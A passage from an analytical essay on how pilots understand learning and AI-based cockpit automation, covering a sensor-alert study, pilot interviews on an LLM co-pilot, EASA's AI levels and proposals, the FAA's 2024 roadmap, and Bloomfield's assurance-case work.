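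The software never alerts the pilot to a normal discrepancy and always alerts the pilot to a dangerous one. At the two severity levels in between, it learns from the pilot. If the pilot accepts an alert, another alert at that level becomes more likely, and if the pilot rejects it, another becomes less likely. A severity bar on the display is red at the levels where the software will alert the pilot and green where it will not. This is a sensible design because the pilot only needs to predict whether the software will issue an alert, and the bar shows this without the learned numbers.

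A second, more detailed screen displays the numbers themselves, and they are easier to misread. One example is a score of 0.95 for "Warn Low" on the inertial unit, which Ganeriwala and colleagues describe as confidence. During training, the software received +1 when its decision matched the pilot's preference and −1 when it did not. If the score were a plain average of these rewards, 0.95 would mean that 39 decisions out of 40 had matched:

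(39 − 1) / 40 = 0.95

The number would then record past approval. A pilot could easily take it for the probability that the sensor is wrong.

That score is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The table of pilot preferences lists no warnings for the inertial unit at either level, and the preferences of the simulated pilot used in training included them only from level 2 upwards. If "low" means level 1, the software had learned, with high confidence, a preference that appears in neither place. The score may come from a different training run, but Ganeriwala and colleagues do not explain it. A pilot would not be able to tell from the screen that anything was wrong.

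A script supplied the responses in place of real pilots, so the study shows that the software can learn and display an alert threshold, but not that the display improves anyone's understanding. A script is also more consistent than a person. A pilot might reject an alert because it is false, because the fault is already known, or because the approach is busy, and the software would learn the same thing from each rejection.

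Ganeriwala and colleagues also analysed a formal model of the exchange between pilot and software, including the case where the pilot does not respond. They found a two-step sequence in which the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one had been available. In the simulation, the software can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds. This handles the unresponsive pilot but introduces an indirect mode change. A pilot who spends ten seconds on the radio could look back and find the aircraft navigating by a different sensor.

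The formal model includes the pilot's response but not how much that response changes later alerts, so it leaves out the learning. The proof therefore covers only the part of the system that behaves like conventional automation. A pilot's mental model of the part that learns is more likely to go out of date.

### What pilots make of AI advice

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a cockpit guide built on a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. In interviews, 13 pilots, including two professional Black Hawk helicopter pilots, valued it for complicated tasks before flight, such as setting waypoints. The two Black Hawk pilots thought experienced crews would not use it in regular operations. They saw more promise in training, where novices still have to learn where the controls are and what they do.

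The experts' reaction is plausible, since a pilot who knows a procedure gains little from prompts. But a guide that novices like might also make them less able to recall the procedure on their own. An instructor would have to test them without the guide to find out.

An adviser that only recommends an answer leaves the pilot in the checking role that Woods criticised. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study at LMU Munich, compared AI recommendations with "continuous support" in simulated incidents. Pilots with continuous support could use the system before anything went wrong, and so could start forming their own view of the options. The experimenters encouraged all the pilots to consider whatever they would in a real flight, including calls to their company or to air traffic control, which makes the test more realistic than one in which the computer holds every relevant fact. But each session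 lasted only about 90 minutes, so it could not reproduce the habits of a pilot who has received good advice for a year.

Ganeriwala and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sadler and others, on pilots using an automated flight planner, for the claim that transparency increases trust. More trust is an improvement only if the pilots still reject bad advice. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that explanations have the following effect (the numbers are invented):

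| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76 |
| With explanations | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87 |

An experimenter who measured only agreement would report a success. The explanations led to nine more good decisions but also two more bad ones, and a single bad diversion could do more harm than nine good ones prevent. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice, preferably advice that the explanation makes sound reasonable.

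### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing down what a learned system should explain to its operator. It sorts AI applications by how they divide work and authority between the machine and the person. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, describes four broad levels. Level 0 has no direct contact with an operator, and level 3 may run with little or no human intervention. The levels between them concern pilots most directly. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, divides these further and sets out how much explanation each needs:

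| Level | Example in the cockpit | Explanation for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Enhanced visual detection of other aircraft | Nothing beyond the existing cockpit rules |
| 1B: assistance | An adviser that recommends where to divert | Enough for the crew to use the result in their own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | An assistant that configures the aircraft for approach | Feedback on what the system has decided or done, and explanations that help the crew work with it |

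Level 2B adds collaboration. The concept paper proposes five qualities for judging an explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It also calls for designers to balance the amount of detail against the effort of understanding it. In the diversion example, "crosswind at A" might be all a busy crew could use, and a complete account of the network's calculation would be valid but useless to them.

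EASA does not treat explanation as a way to make pilots trust a system regardless of how well it works. The concept paper points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust, and it shouldn't. The 2026 paper warns that people may trust the outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The levels depend on how the pilot uses a system, which is a weakness because two systems used in the same way can fail differently. A traffic display that relies on signals from other aircraft will not show an aircraft that sends none, and this is easy to explain to a pilot. A camera-based detector trained mostly on airliners might miss a white glider over snow, and even its designers might not know this. EASA expects designers to test the detector across a declared range of operating conditions, which should reduce such failures. But the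 pilot would still need to know when an empty display means that no aircraft are nearby, and level 1A requires no more explanation for the detector than for existing equipment.

EASA would also require designers to record enough data to reconstruct how the system and the crew interacted before an accident. If a network's weights stay the same, investigators with a recording of its inputs and outputs could rerun the network, and would not need the kind of inference they needed at Strasbourg. They would also need the version that was running on the day of the accident if the weights changed in service.

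These provisions are not yet binding. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet issued its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, as in the sensor study) and symbolic AI, which uses written rules.

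Most of the AI projects that aviation companies bring to EASA use machine learning, but written rules may be becoming slightly more common again. The 2024 concept paper notes that high safety standards are pushing some projects back towards knowledge-based methods.

### The FAA's position

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once in service, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they require equipment to perform its intended function safely, however it was built. Each updated version of a learned system would need its own safety assurance. The roadmap treats systems that learn in service as a research topic that may need new regulations.

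For pilots, the distinction between fixed networks and systems that learn in service may matter more than the one between rules and networks. A crew can get used to a fixed network even if nobody can fully explain it, because its behavior doesn't change. A system that learns in service can change its behavior, making a pilot's correct mental model wrong. A simpler version of this problem occurred before the Mount Erebus crash, when the airline changed the flight's coordinates without telling the crew.

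Existing regulations may still apply to machine-learning systems, but the usual methods for showing compliance do not. Engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, which the FAA says they cannot do when the design consists of thousands of learned weights. It also warns that engineers may be unable to identify how a network could fail.

The roadmap says that pilots need a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions. If the designer cannot list the malfunctions, an instructor cannot teach them, and the roadmap does not resolve this problem. Pilots could still learn the conditions in which engineers tested the system and how to fly without it. That may often be enough, but it is weaker than knowing, for example, that the autothrottle will not protect their speed in HOLD mode.

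The FAA also tells designers to treat AI as a computer, not a person. Under its roadmap, AI can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a co-pilot or take part in crew resource management, the way pilots share work and check each other. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming". The agencies differ partly in vocabulary, since both want a clear division of responsibility. But a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail like one, for example by hesitating when unsure, whereas a neural network can give an answer with high confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training.

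### What has reached the aircraft

Aviation already uses machine learning in at least one limited form. According to the FAA, the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance (ACAS X) use risk models developed through machine learning instead of the older scenario-based design method. Learning during design is easier to accept than learning in flight because engineers can test the finished system before any pilot uses it.

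Other cockpit systems are less advanced. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In September 2026 EASA still described aircrew assistance as an application that companies were exploring. Its concept paper works through several examples, including visual landing guidance with the Swiss company Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing.

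FOR-DEC AI, a system by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew organise information and compare options, was one of the ten finalists in a competition EASA held that month. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the system's reasoning is meant to be traceable. Reaching the final does not show that crews can follow that reasoning in flight. An experiment in which some of the system's advice is wrong would be a good way to test the claim.

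### How far aviation's lessons carry over

The FAA's roadmap most clearly states the view that AI is, for the pilot, more automation. It says that problems between people and automation should be handled as such, rather than as AI problems, unless AI brings risks that other automation lacks. There is much to support this. Pilots have long relied on flight computers without checking them, just as a pilot might accept a network's diversion advice. Automation without a neural network misled the Amsterdam crew about their thrust.

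According to a summary by Ganeriwala and colleagues, Alves, Rushby and colleagues argued in 2018 that handing control back to a person, long a cornerstone of aviation safety, becomes insufficient as systems grow more autonomous and adaptive. The crash of Air France 447 had already shown how dangerous a sudden handover can be. The crew might also be unable to tell what a learned system had been doing or why it had stopped.

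The two views differ less than they seem to, because one concerns the problem and the other the remedy. Pilots of a learned system will still need to know what is controlling the aircraft and what it will do next. But several of aviation's existing remedies depend on a list of the system's states. The MD-11 redesign gave each vertical behaviour a name, and Rushby searched every reachable state of his simplified autopilot. A network has no such list unless its designers restrict it to a few outputs and add rules to govern them. Where they do, as with the fixed ends of the alert scale in the sensor study, the old methods should work reasonably well.

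When a pilot asks a language model to explain a recommendation, the model generates text that may be clear and relevant but wrong about how the recommendation came about. MYCIN's replies to "why?" were often unhelpful, but they did describe the program. The FAA warns pilots not to think of AI as another human with whom they can reason or negotiate, but that advice will be hard to follow if the interface is designed for conversation.

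### Who has to understand the system

Safety engineers face a version of the same problem with assurance cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that automated tools can produce more of this documentation while the people who rely on it understand less. They may mistake fluent text for comprehension and discover the gap only when somebody asks them to explain the system step by step.

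Bloomfield proposes requiring engineers to demonstrate understanding. An "Understanding Basis" would justify why the available understanding is sufficient for a decision, and in a "Personal Understanding Statement" each participant would write down what they understand so that others could challenge it. The proposal builds on Assurance 2.0, a method he developed with Rushby for stating claims, evidence, assumptions and possible objections explicitly. The models in such an assurance case need not be complete. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Bloomfield holds that a simplification can improve understanding if it is "true enough" for its purpose. In the cockpit, "climb to 14,000 and stop" is a good example of such a simplification.

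Explicit models have a strong case where the system itself is opaque, because a reviewer can question a stated assumption but can't question a network's weights in the same way. However, Bloomfield presents the method as work in progress and proposes ways to evaluate it, but has not yet shown that it improves decisions. The method is also meant for developers, assessors and decision makers, not for pilots, and a simplification that is true enough for certifying a network may not be true enough for predicting its next output in flight. Somebody would still have to work out which few facts the crew need, put them on a display or into training, and test whether pilots can use them when the system's advice is wrong.
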